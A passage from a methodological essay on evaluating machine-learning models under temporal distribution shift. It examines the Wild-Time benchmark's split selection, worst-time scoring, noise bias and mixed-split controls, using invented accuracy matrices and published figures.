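For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried splits ranging from 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing to 80% for training and 20% for testing. They ran ERM on each and kept the split with the largest gap between the average in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. If D(s) is the drop for split s, and S is the set of candidate splits, the reported drop is

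$$\max_{s \in S} D(s) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} D(s).$$

The two sides are equal only if every split gives the same drop.

The invented matrix shows how large the difference can be. With five years of data, the rule allows a split after year 2, 3 or 4. For simplicity, the diagonal serves as the in-distribution score, whereas Wild-Time averages over all training timestamps.

| Split after | ID accuracy | Average accuracy on later years | Drop |
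|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 91 | 81.7 | 9.3 |
| Year 3 | 88 | 82.5 | 5.5 |
| Year 4 | 84 | 85.0 | −1.0 |

Under Wild-Time's rule, the split would fall after year 2 and the reported drop would be 9.3 points. The average drop over the three splits is 4.6 points, and with the latest cutoff the model does slightly better on future data. A reader who took 9.3 points as the normal drop for an old model would expect about twice the average loss.

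Random error adds to the problem. Suppose six candidate splits have the same true drop, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The largest of the six measurements will be about 1.3 points too high on average. Real candidate splits share much of their data, so their errors are partly correlated and the inflation is smaller. Retraining with new seeds after choosing the split removes the part of the inflation due to random seeds, but the split is still the harshest candidate.

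If Yao and colleagues considered every boundary in the allowed range, they chose from 34 for Yearbook, six each for FMoW-Time and arXiv, three for HuffPost and two for the hospital data. Yearbook therefore had the most chances of an extreme result, and its results also vary a lot between training runs.

Holzinger and Colletti's Amazon results show that the cutoff matters in real data too. For recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, the squared error was at most 0.128 higher on future reviews than on held-out reviews when averaged over all cutoffs, but 0.242 higher for the earliest cutoff they examined. They point out that later cutoffs have fewer future years. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the cutoff with that of the window length, which a fixed K would keep constant.

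Choosing the split date where ERM's performance drops most also puts ERM at a disadvantage when it is compared with other methods. Yao and colleagues still found no method that was consistently more robust than ERM. The choice of split is unlikely to explain that result, because it should have favored the other methods.

To estimate typical decay, the evaluator should report the drop for every reasonable split date, or fix one date beforehand for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as a planned product release. The Wild-Time package from Yao and colleagues has a setting for this date, so others can rerun the benchmark with different split dates.

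### Errors in the published splits

Before using that setting, it helps to check whether the split date belongs to the training or test period, because Yao and colleagues define it as the last training timestamp in the main text and as the first test timestamp in the appendix. They also give 2016 as the split for both HuffPost and arXiv, although 2016 is a test year for HuffPost and a training year for arXiv.

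The two definitions could also explain why the Yearbook totals count the 828 portraits from 1970 twice. The main text uses another definition, with training data from before 1970 and test data from after 1970, which leaves out that year altogether. It describes these periods as 40 and 30 years long, but the test period, from 1971 to 2013, is 43 years long.

The printed totals do not prove that the experiments used 1970 twice. The instructions for the software name the split setting without explaining how it treats the boundary year, so only the code or a rerun can settle the question. The possible effect on the average is small. If the reported 79.50% covers 44 years and includes a score of 98% for 1970, the other 43 years average

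$$\frac{44 \times 79.50 - 98}{43} \approx 79.07\%,$$

which is 0.4 points lower.

For FMoW-Time, the descriptions differ by several years. The test-set sizes below come from adding up the yearly counts.

| Place in the paper | Training period | Test period | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 22,108 |
| Appendix, description of the task | First 12 years | Last 4 years | 38,173 |
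| Appendix, description of the data | "First 11 years (2002–2013)" | "Remaining 5 years (2013–2018)" | 42,023 |
| Appendix, printed totals | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 42,023 |

The date ranges in the data description match the totals if each range excludes its final year, as Python ranges do, so this version is the most likely. The version in the main text also breaks the selection rule, since 14 of 16 years is 87.5% of the timeline and the limit is 80%. Its dates may be left over from WILDS, where the satellite test period starts in 2016.

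The leaderboard on the Wild-Time website lists an average accuracy of 51.99% and a worst-year accuracy of 48.79% for ERM on the satellite images in FMoW-Time, while the paper lists 54.07% and 46.00%. The ERM scores for the other five tasks are identical. A different test period could produce both the lower average and the higher minimum, but the website has no explanation for the change. A new result on FMoW-Time is therefore hard to compare with either set of figures unless the researcher also reruns ERM on the same split.

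### How far ahead to test

The length of the evaluation window changes the result even if the model and split date stay the same. For the model trained on year 1 in the invented matrix, the average accuracy is 86% with a one-year window, 83% with two years, 78.7% with three and 77.5% with four. The worst score is 86% with one year, 80% with two, and 70% with three or four. Extending a window can raise or lower the average, but it cannot raise the worst score.

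Averaging the matrix along its diagonals shows accuracy by the time since the training cutoff:

| Years since cutoff | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88.4 | 85.0 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| Number of cells | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The columns contain different models, which may explain part of the apparent steady decline. Only the model trained on year 1 is tested four years ahead, and it has the least training data. Comparing near and far windows within a row is fairer because the model stays the same. The model trained on year 1 averages 83% over the next two years and 72% over the two after that. The model trained through year 2 declines much less, from 82.5% over the next two years to 80% in the third.

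Holzinger and Colletti plotted accuracy on Yearbook against the number of years since the cutoff. The convolutional networks started near 90% and declined fastest. Further from the cutoff, the curves for different architectures converged and crossed, and in the most distant years every model was close to 50%, the level of guessing. Averaging over many such years makes the models look more alike than they are in the near future. Separate scores for near and far windows avoid this and show when one model overtakes another.

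The window can also determine which methods can be evaluated. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) applied Eval-Fix to 18 small tabular datasets, ten real-world and eight synthetic. Their model is a neural network that takes an entire training set as input and predicts the labels of new examples in a single pass. They pretrained it on artificial datasets in which the relations between variables change over time, so that it could learn to extrapolate such changes.

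In these tests, Helli and colleagues' new model reached an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest existing method. But they left two specialized methods, DRAIN and GI, out of the main comparison because neither extrapolates well beyond the near future. The new model did better than both on one synthetic dataset where they had previously done well. The main result therefore concerns methods that can handle a long window. A team that updates its model every month would need a comparison over shorter windows that includes DRAIN and GI.

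Helli and colleagues also give the model the time index of each test example. This is legitimate, since a deployed system has access to the current date. A model must not receive information from the test period that would be unavailable at the time of prediction, such as statistics computed from the whole period.

The evaluation window should cover the longest time the model is likely to stay in use without an update. If a team plans to retrain every year but sometimes misses a round, a window of two or three years is more informative than one of forty.

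### Gaps between training and test data

Wild-Time starts testing at the first timestamp after the training cutoff, as do Holzinger and Colletti. With yearly timestamps, a headline from January 1, 2016 can therefore be in the test set while one from the day before is in the training set. If headlines are spread evenly over each year, those in the first test year are on average one year newer than those in the last training year. For the three-year hospital blocks, the average difference is three years, so the first future score covers very different lengths of time in different datasets.

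Leaving a gap between the training and test periods can make the test more realistic, because labels take time to arrive. In the readmission task, for example, a hospital doesn't know whether a patient has returned within 15 days until those days have passed, so a model trained on January 1 can't use complete labels for patients discharged in the last half of December. Preparing and approving a new model takes further time. The gap should equal the delay between the newest usable label and the first real prediction.

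A gap can also reduce the overlap between neighboring periods. A news story that continues over New Year may produce nearly identical headlines on both sides of a split. This is less of a concern for Yearbook because its portraits show high-school seniors, who normally appear in only one graduating class.

Gaps can make the measured drop larger or smaller. In the invented matrix, skipping the first future year lowers the average for the model trained through year 2 from 81.7% to 79%. For the model trained through year 3, the average rises from 82.5% to 83%, because the skipped year is the difficult year 4. A gap longer than the real delay also discards the period that matters most to a team that updates often.

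### Choosing the validation period

Tuning requires examples from before the test period that the model has not trained on. Wild-Time takes them at random from every training year. This uses all the years evenly, but it favors settings that suit the past, which may not be best for the future. On the Amazon reviews, Holzinger and Colletti found that the models with the lowest error on held-out reviews were among the worst on reviews from far enough into the future.

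The alternative is to validate on the most recent part of the training period. Suppose the split in the invented example falls after year 3. The evaluator trains on years 1 and 2 and chooses the settings that do best on year 3, where the accuracy in the matrix is 87%. The evaluator should then retrain on all three years with those settings. Compared with keeping the model trained through year 2, this raises accuracy from 78% to 82% on year 4 and from 80% to 83% on year 5.

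Even this method doesn't reliably predict the next year's accuracy. The 87% on year 3 is only a point below the 88% on random held-out examples, and both are well above the retrained model's 82% on year 4. Validation on recent data tests how well a model predicts forward in time, but a single year may be unusually easy or hard. Repeating the step with several cutoffs gives a more stable choice of settings but requires more training runs.

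For its satellite images, WILDS used the three years between the training and test periods (2013 to 2015) for validation. In FMoW-Time, Yao and colleagues moved those years into the test period, so testing starts immediately after training.

Setting aside the latest timestamp for validation can remove much of the training data. The 2012 images are the newest in the FMoW-Time training set and make up 28% of it, so retraining on them after tuning matters. The hospital data have only two training blocks, so validating on the second leaves one for training. With so few timestamps, validating on random held-out examples may be the only practical choice.

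Holzinger and Colletti avoid the problem by training for a fixed number of passes through the data and always using the final model. They use one type of optimizer for all image models and another for all text models. This setup prevents the choice of validation period from favoring one architecture over another, but the fixed settings may suit some architectures better than others.

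## Computing average and worst-time performance

Wild-Time summarizes a model's scores at each later timestamp by their mean and minimum. Forty-three yearly accuracies for each of thirteen methods are too many to compare by eye.

### One split date

Let $R_t$ be the model's performance at timestamp t, and $\mathcal{T}^{ts}$ the set of test timestamps. For Eval-Fix, Yao and colleagues define

$$\text{Avg} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^{ts}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}^{ts}} R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}^{ts}} R_t.$$

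In the invented five-year matrix, the model trained on year 1 scores 86%, 80%, 70% and 74% on years 2 to 5. Its average performance is 77.5% and its worst-time performance is 70%. For a measure where lower is better, such as squared error, the worst-time score is the maximum.

Neither score depends on the order of the years. A model with accuracies of 74%, 70%, 80% and 86% would have the same average and minimum as the model from the matrix. A team that replaces its model after two years would still much prefer the model from the matrix, which averages 83% over those years instead of 72%. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) make a related point in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that, of two models with the same gap between ID and OOD accuracy, one may degrade immediately and never recover while the other adapts quickly.

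The evaluator also has to decide whether to average over training runs before or after taking the minimum. Suppose one run scores 70% and then 80% in two test years, and another scores 80% and then 70%. Each run has a minimum of 70%, so the mean of the minima is 70%. Averaging the runs first gives 75% in both years, so the minimum is 75%. Taking the minimum within each run is the better choice because a team deploys a single trained model. Yao and colleagues print a standard deviation over three runs beside each worst-time score, which implies that they took the minimum within each run.

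### A moving split date

For Eval-Stream, let $R_{i,j}$ be the performance at timestamp j of the model trained through timestamp i, and S the set of cutoffs. With windows of K timestamps, the scores are

$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{|S|K}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_{i,j}, \qquad \text{Worst}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\ \min_{i<j\leq i+K} R_{i,j}.$$

With K = 2, the invented matrix has three cutoffs with a full window:

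| Trained through | Accuracy on the next two years | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 86, 80 | 83.0 | 80 |
| Year 2 | 87, 78 | 82.5 | 78 |
| Year 3 | 82, 83 | 82.5 | 82 |
| Mean of the rows | | 82.7 | 80.0 |

The stream worst is 80.0%, even though the model trained through year 2 scores 78% on year 4, because the formula averages the minimum from each window instead of taking the minimum of all the cells. The stream worst is therefore the lowest accuracy a team would see between updates in a typical window.

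Averaging can therefore hide a single very bad window. Window minima of 90%, 90% and 60% give the same stream worst as three minima of 80%. A team that cannot tolerate 60% at any time should also check the lowest cell.

When K is 1, each window has only one score, so the average and the worst are the same. K is 1 for the two hospital tasks, and Yao and colleagues plot only one score for them.

Their printed formula averages over all timestamps in the dataset, including the last ones, which don't have K successors. Applied literally, it divides the sum of the seven available cells in the invented matrix by ten, giving an average of 58.1%, lower than any score in the table. Another option is to keep the short window after year 4, which contains only the 85% score. This raises the stream average to 83.3% and the stream worst to 81.3%, so including short windows can make the model look more robust.

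Using only full windows avoids this. Iovine and colleagues reran the official Wild-Time code on the satellite images and reported results for ten training years, the same as the number of cutoffs with a full six-year window. This suggests that the software leaves out the short windows, but anyone publishing a stream score should still state which cutoffs it includes.

### Weighting timestamps or examples

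Both averages give each timestamp the same weight, regardless of how many examples it has. In FMoW-Time, 2016 has 15,959 test images and 2013 has 3,850, but each year makes up a fifth of the average. An image from 2013 therefore counts about four times as much as one from 2016.

The alternative is to weight each timestamp by its number of examples $n_t$:

$$\text{Avg}_{\text{examples}} = \frac{\sum_t n_t R_t}{\sum_t n_t}.$$

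For accuracy, the average weighted by each year's number of examples equals the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. Suppose year 4 of the invented matrix has 4,000 examples and the other years have 1,000 each. The model trained on year 1 then has an average accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 77.5% when the years are weighted equally, because most of the examples come from its worst year.

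Weighting each year equally makes sense if the question is how well the model performs over time and the number of examples per year just depends on how the data happened to be collected, as seems partly true of the satellite images and the arXiv titles. Weighting by the number of examples would then make some years matter more for no good reason.

Weighting by examples is better for estimating the total number of errors if the counts resemble the future workload. If they don't, the evaluator can replace $n_t$ with the number of predictions the system is likely to make in each period. For example, a news site that expects to publish twice as many articles next year as this year should give next year twice the weight of this year.

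Yao and colleagues also weight the training years equally when they compute ID performance. In the satellite dataset, the 448 held-out images from 2002 count as much as the 6,438 from 2012. A model trained mostly on recent images may do worse on the early years, which would lower the ID average and make the drop look smaller than if every image counted equally.

Choosing weights is more complicated for MIMIC-Mortality because the measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. The average of two blocks' AUCs reflects only comparisons between patients in the same block, while the pooled AUC also includes comparisons across blocks, so no choice of weights turns the average into the pooled AUC. If a model's risk scores drift upward for everyone, its AUC could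 stay high within each block but be lower after pooling.

### When the two scores rank methods differently

In five of the six Wild-Time tasks, different methods have the highest average score and the highest worst-time score. The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | Highest average | Highest worst-time score |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | SWA, 84.25 (3.06) | Fine-tuning, 69.62 (3.38) |
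| FMoW-Time | ERM, 54.07 (0.25) | SWA, 46.01 (0.78) |
| MIMIC-Readmission | EWC, 66.40 (0.09) | EWC, 64.69 (0.01) |
| MIMIC-Mortality | CORAL-T, 77.98 (2.57) | GroupDRO-T, 71.40 (6.84) |
| HuffPost | mixup, 71.18 (1.17) | SWA, 69.52 (0.10) |
| arXiv | EWC, 50.40 (0.11) | Fine-tuning, 48.19 (0.41) |

SWA averages the parameters a network passes through during training. Fine-tuning updates the network on one timestamp after another, and EWC does this too but limits how much the parameters that mattered for earlier timestamps can change. CORAL-T penalizes differences between the features of different time windows, GroupDRO-T focuses training on the window with the highest loss, and mixup trains on blends of examples.

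On Yearbook, the top three methods by average performance are SWA, LISA (another method that blends examples) and fine-tuning, in that order. Ranking them by worst-time performance reverses the order, with SWA last of the three at 67.90%.

Most of these reversals are too small to trust. On FMoW-Time and arXiv, the method with the best worst-time performance leads the method with the best average performance by 0.01 points. For the larger reversals, a rough standard error for the difference between two methods is $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/3}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the methods' standard deviations over three training runs.

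| Comparison | Difference in average | Standard error | Difference in worst | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, SWA minus fine-tuning | 2.27 | 2.0 | −1.72 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-Mortality, CORAL-T minus GroupDRO-T | 1.10 | 3.1 | −6.59 | 7.4 |
| HuffPost, mixup minus SWA | 0.20 | 0.7 | −0.63 | 0.2 |

On Yearbook and MIMIC-Mortality, three more runs could easily reverse either ranking. The HuffPost result is the strongest of the three. Mixup and SWA have nearly the same average there, but SWA does better in its worst year by almost three standard errors. This is still only suggestive, because a standard error estimated from three runs is imprecise.

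The mortality scores for CORAL-T also look odd. There are only two test blocks, so the better block's score can be calculated from the average and the minimum. For CORAL-T, this gives an AUC of 2 × 77.98 − 64.81 = 91.15, which is higher than its ID score of 88.77. The same calculation gives between 73 and 82 for the other ten methods, all well below their ID scores. A misprint could explain this, but the version of CORAL without time windows gives a similarly high 89.04. It would be worth rerunning the models and checking each block separately before relying on this reversal.

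Newer benchmarks also show that models with good average performance are not always stable over time. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) tests forecasting models on observations that arrive after the models' release. One of them, Toto-1.0, ranks second on forecast error but has an average rank of only 10.50 for stability. Another, Moirai-2.0, ranks first on both. The stability measure tracks fluctuations, so a poor stability rank does not necessarily mean poor worst-time performance.

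### How noise lowers the minimum

Random errors partly cancel in an average but not in a minimum, which tends to come from a timestamp that is both hard for the model and scored low by chance. The worst-time score is therefore too low on average, even if the score for each timestamp is unbiased.

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in every year from 1971 to 2013. As calculated earlier, each yearly score then has a standard error of about 1.8 points. For m timestamps with n examples each and a constant true accuracy p, the expected minimum is approximately

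$$E[\text{Worst}] \approx p - c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 2.19 for 43. The expected worst year on Yearbook is thus 80 − 2.19 × 1.83, or about 76%. A reader could take this for a four-point dip in a bad year, although the model is equally accurate in all of them.

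The noise is larger in years with fewer portraits. Yearbook has about 590 portraits per year for 1980 to 1984, but only about 310 for 2005 to 2013. Chance alone would therefore make a year in the last decade the worst disproportionately often, and an evaluator could mistake this for the model getting worse with age.

The next table applies the formula to the five tasks that use accuracy. It uses ERM's average score as p and accounts for the different sizes of the timestamps.

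| Task | Test timestamps | Examples per timestamp | Expected loss from noise, in points | ERM's average minus its worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 43 | About 480 | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| FMoW-Time | 5 | 3,850–15,959 | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| HuffPost | 3 | 3,890–11,721 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| arXiv | 6 | 99,739–223,602 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 2 | 57,490 and 67,417 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The effect is negligible for the hospital data. Repeated admissions of the same patient are not independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher than 0.1 points, but still small.

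These losses are roughly upper limits. If the true accuracies differ between years, only the few lowest years are likely to produce the minimum, so noise has fewer chances to lower it. Test-set noise therefore explains at most about a quarter of ERM's 16.4-point gap on Yearbook, which means some years really are much harder for these models than others.

The spread over training runs does not reveal this bias. All three runs use the same test portraits, so if the portraits from one year happen to be unusually hard, every run is likely to score low on them. Adding runs makes the mean of the minima more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true worst-time performance. Averaging many windows in Eval-Stream doesn't remove the bias either. For a model with constant accuracy on Yearbook, the minimum over each ten-year window would be about 2.8 points too low, and so would the mean of these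 minima.

### Comparing and reporting worst-time scores

Because of this bias, worst-time scores from different datasets are not comparable. A perfectly stable model could have a four-point gap between its average and worst scores on Yearbook and almost none on the hospital data. The worst-time score also depends on the unit of time. Grouping the Yearbook test years into five-year blocks would raise the stable model's expected worst score from about 76% to about 79%.

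The same problem occurs when researchers compare a model's performance across groups of people. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated a model's scores for 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups. The measured gap between the best and worst groups was too large on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An evaluator could conclude that a model treats language groups more unequally than age groups only because there are more language groups.

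Benchmarks also define "worst" differently. In the WILDS version of the satellite task, worst-case accuracy is the accuracy in the lowest-scoring region. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), that region is usually Africa, which has the second-fewest training images. In FMoW-Time, it is the accuracy in the lowest-scoring year, measured across all regions. The two figures are not directly comparable, even for the same images.

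A worst-time score needs a confidence interval, but the bootstrap, the most common way of computing one, fails here. It repeatedly draws new test sets of the same size from the existing examples, with replacement, and recalculates the score. The original scores already contain random error, and resampling adds more. For the model with a constant accuracy of 80% on Yearbook, the bootstrap minima would center near 74%, below the 76% expected from the original test set.

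Lum and colleagues demonstrated this with the variance of a model's scores across 100 groups. When all the groups had the same true accuracy, none of 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained the correct variance of zero, though about 95% should have. Subtracting the expected noise once was not enough, but after they also subtracted the noise that the bootstrap adds, the intervals contained the true variance in 93% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the simulation.

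Their correction applies to the variance, which can replace the minimum when the goal is to measure how much a model's scores fluctuate. Its basic form subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance of the scores. If yearly accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and each has a standard error of 1.83 points, the estimated true standard deviation is $\sqrt{5^2 - 1.83^2}$, or 4.7 points.

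A simple way to get an interval for the minimum is to compute yearly intervals that all hold at the same time. With 43 years, each interval must extend about 3.25 standard errors in both directions, instead of the usual 1.96. The true worst-time accuracy then lies between the lowest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. For 480 portraits per year and an observed minimum of 76%, that range is about 70% to 82%, so the data are compatible with a model whose true accuracy never drops below 80%.

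Another approach is to split the test set randomly in half, find the worst year in one half, and score that year on the other. Because the second half was not used to choose the year, its score is an unbiased estimate of performance in that year. But the chosen year may not be the true worst one, so the score tends to overestimate the minimum. The ordinary minimum tends to underestimate it, so reporting both gives a sense of the uncertainty.

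Timestamps with very few examples need a different remedy. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that the variance of a group's score is typically inversely proportional to the number of examples. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) calls the raw minimum over camera-trap locations "extremely brittle" because some locations have only a handful of pictures, so one mistake can decide the result. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing groups, lets the user set a minimum group size and uses a special interval for AUC in groups of 50 or fewer, where the standard method is unreliable.

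Keeping the noise bias below one point on Yearbook would require about 7,700 portraits for each of the 43 years, but the whole test period has fewer than 21,000. Merging neighboring years is more realistic. Leaving out years with little data would also reduce the noise, but a sparse year may be when something changed, and the newest year in a dataset is often incomplete. Lum and colleagues likewise object to removing small groups of people, because it can exclude those who are already marginalized.

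The evaluator can also replace the minimum with a less extreme score, such as the 10th percentile. For the product reviews in WILDS, the standard measure is the model's accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports a lower average for its new method, Fish, than for ERM, but the same 10th-percentile accuracy. On Yearbook, if a model's true accuracy were 80% every year, the 10th percentile of its yearly scores would be close to 78%. Adding more years would hardly change that figure, whereas the minimum would keep falling.

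*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) measures a model's worst performance among groups that make up at least a chosen share of the data, and provides confidence intervals for large samples. A temporal version could look for the period with the worst performance among those that contain at least a tenth of the test examples.

### Checking the 20% drop

In their abstract, Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% from ID to OOD data under both protocols. Their ERM results for Eval-Fix can be used to check this figure. The relative drop is the drop in points divided by the ID score.

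| Task | ID | OOD average | Drop in points | Relative drop | OOD worst | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.5 | 18.9% | 63.09 | 34.9 | 35.6% |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.0 | 6.9% | 46.00 | 12.1 | 20.8% |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.7 | 16.0% | 59.46 | 13.5 | 18.5% |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.0 | 19.8% | 65.80 | 25.1 | 27.6% |
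| HuffPost | 79.40 | 70.42 | 9.0 | 11.3% | 68.71 | 10.7 | 13.5% |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.8 | 14.6% | 44.09 | 9.7 | 18.0% |
| Mean | | | 11.5 | 14.6% | | 17.7 | 22.3% |

None of the four mean drops is 20%. Average performance falls by much less, 11.5 points or 14.6%. The drop to the worst timestamp is 17.7 points or 22.3%, but it compares an average over the training years with a minimum over the test years, so part of it would appear even if nothing changed over time.

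Variation between training runs does not explain the difference, since the standard error of the 11.5-point mean is about 1.2 points if the errors are independent. Including the other methods does not explain it either. Their relative drops in average performance, averaged within each task and then over the six tasks, come to about 14%. The 20% may be left over from the workshop version, which included the drug data, where the drop was much larger, but the paper does not explain the calculation. The Eval-Stream results appear only as plots, so there are no printed scores for checking the claim under that protocol.

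Even a correct mean would describe the tasks poorly, because Yearbook and MIMIC-Mortality each lose about 18 points while the other four lose 8 on average. The mean also mixes accuracy with AUC, and points on the two metrics are not equivalent.

Holzinger and Colletti cite Wild-Time for a degradation of roughly 20% on the arXiv task alone. ERM's relative drop in average accuracy on that task is 14.6%. The 18.0% drop to the worst year is closer to their figure, but they do not mention the worst year. To avoid confusion, papers that report a drop should name the task and the score, and state whether the drop is in points or relative to the ID score.

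### Choosing a score for a decision

Average performance suits decisions where a good period can make up for a bad one. If a publisher uses a model to sort its archive and an editor corrects the mistakes, the editor's workload depends on the total number of errors. The publisher should choose the model with the best average, weighted by the number of articles in each period.

Worst-time performance is more useful when a system has to meet a minimum standard throughout its use. A hospital that relies on mortality predictions can't compensate for three years of poor warnings with better ones later. If the standard is at least 75% accuracy every year, a model with scores of 86%, 80%, 70% and 74% fails in two of the four years, while a model that stays at 76% passes, although its average is 1.5 points lower. When yearly test sets are small, the hospital should compare the standard with the lower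 end of the confidence interval.

For a team that updates its model regularly, the stream average estimates performance across all updates, and the stream worst estimates the lowest performance between one update and the next. If the model must never fall below the standard, the relevant measure is the lowest score in any window.

All of these scores measure the performance users would experience, including any drop caused by harder later examples. To compare how robust models are to change, Iovine and colleagues divide the average future accuracy by the accuracy of an oracle, a model trained on data from the test period.

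## Telling distribution shift apart from harder data

A model's accuracy can fall on data from after its training period because the model is out of date or because the later examples are harder for any model. Retraining on newer data would restore most of the lost accuracy in the first case but help little in the second. The gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance combines both effects, so a developer can't tell from the gap alone whether retraining is worthwhile.

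Telling distribution shift apart from harder data requires a second model trained on data from the test period. If that model also does badly on the test period, the data from that period is hard.

### The mixed-split control

In a mixed split, the training data come from all timestamps, including the test period, and the test examples stay the same. Yao and colleagues ran this control with ERM on all six Wild-Time tasks. It divides the drop into two parts:

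$$\text{ID} - \text{OOD} = (\text{ID} - \text{Mixed}) + (\text{Mixed} - \text{OOD})$$

The first part estimates how much harder the later examples are, and the second estimates how much performance the model loses because it was trained only on past data.

| Task | ID | OOD average, standard split | OOD average, mixed split | Points lost to harder examples | Points lost to old training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
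| Yearbook | 97.99 | 79.50 | 94.57 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 | 54.07 | 57.80 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 57.18 | 15.8 | −4.2 |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 90.89 | 72.89 | 91.00 | −0.1 | 18.1 |
| HuffPost | 79.40 | 70.42 | 78.11 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| arXiv | 53.78 | 45.94 | 52.12 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

On every task except readmission, the mixed split recovers most of the drop, from 79% on arXiv to all of it on MIMIC-Mortality. This supports the view that the models are out of date.

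The Yearbook row needed a correction because Yao and colleagues, when reporting the mixed split, list the fine-tuning scores from their main results (81.98% on average and 69.62% in the worst year) as ERM's standard scores. ERM's scores are 79.50% and 63.09%. The correction widens the gap between the two splits from 12.6 to 15.1 points on average, and from 9.0 to 15.5 points in the worst year.

Even with the mixed split, the yearbook network's accuracy in its worst year is 78.57%, 16 points below its average. Test-set noise would explain only a little over two of those points, so at least one year is much harder than the others, even for a network trained on portraits from all of them. ERM's worst year is 34.9 points below its ID score, and more than half of that gap remains with the mixed split. Difficulty therefore affects the worst-time score much more than the average.

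On the readmission task, the mixed split lowers the score by about four points, which contradicts the paper's claim of large gaps on all tasks. Chance could explain the drop, because the standard score varies by 3.45 points between runs and the mixed-split scores have no published standard deviations.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for this task. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues trained on only 30% of the data from each timestamp. Two methods, mixup and LISA, then scored 30.29% in their worst block in every run, probably because they made the same prediction for every patient in that block. If so, the opposite prediction for everyone would have scored 69.71%, which is higher than ERM's accuracy in either test block with either split. The readmission accuracies may therefore depend mostly on how often a model predicts a readmission. AUC doesn't depend on this, so it would better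 show whether newer records help.

### What the mixed split leaves uncontrolled

The mixed split gives the model more training data as well as newer data, so some of the improvement could come from quantity alone. Merging all the years increases the number of training examples by 49% on FMoW-Time, 62% on HuffPost, 82% on arXiv, 86% on the hospital tasks and 124% on Yearbook.

The experiment with 30% of the data gives a rough idea of how much of the mixed split's gain comes from extra training data. On FMoW-Time, ERM reached 50.63% on future images with the smaller training set and 54.07% with the full one. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of examples, 50% more images would add 1 to 1.5 points, about a third of the 3.7 points gained from the mixed split. On arXiv, the smaller training set did just as well (46.07% against 45.94%), so quantity is unlikely to explain the 6.2-point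 gain there. The HuffPost run is uninformative because accuracy fell to 12.32%, close to chance for 11 categories.

A more serious problem is that the mixed model may have trained on its test examples. The OOD test set contains every example from the later years, and the model's training data contain 90% of the examples from each year (80% for the hospital tasks). Yao and colleagues do not mention removing the overlap.

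The effect depends on how often a model trains on each example. With the usual number of updates, the arXiv model would train on 384,000 of 1.85 million titles, so it would cover only about a fifth of the titles in the test set. The yearbook model would train on each portrait in its training set about three times, and the HuffPost model on each headline slightly more than three times. Memorization could raise those two scores and make later examples look easier than they are. On FMoW-Time, the mixed model could also benefit from training on other images of the test locations.

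Even when the setup has no errors, the mixed model can use portraits from 1976 and later to classify one from 1975, which no team could have done at the time. Its score is a reference for how hard the test data are, and a team that retrains every year shouldn't expect to match it.

Old data can also make the mixed model less accurate. Under concept drift, as with the titles about neural network attacks, similar titles have different labels in the old and new data. With this control, the resulting errors would look like difficulty, even though a model trained only on recent titles could avoid them.

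A cleaner control would hold the amount of training data fixed. For HuffPost, an evaluator could train one model on 20,000 headlines from 2012 to 2015, and another on 10,000 of those plus 10,000 from 2016 to 2018. Both models would get the same number of updates and be tested on the roughly 14,400 later headlines that neither had seen. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in their test results would come from the age of the training data.

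### Measuring against an oracle

Iovine and colleagues compare a model with a separate oracle for each test year. Let $A(t,\tau)$ be the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. They define the Temporal Transfer Ratio as

$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}.$$

The denominator is the oracle's accuracy, which is the diagonal entry of the drift matrix for the test year. For the model trained on year 1 of the invented matrix, the ratios are:

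| Test year | Year-1 model | Oracle | Temporal Transfer Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 86 | 91 | 94.5% |
| Year 3 | 80 | 88 | 90.9% |
| Year 4 | 70 | 84 | 83.3% |
| Year 5 | 74 | 89 | 83.1% |

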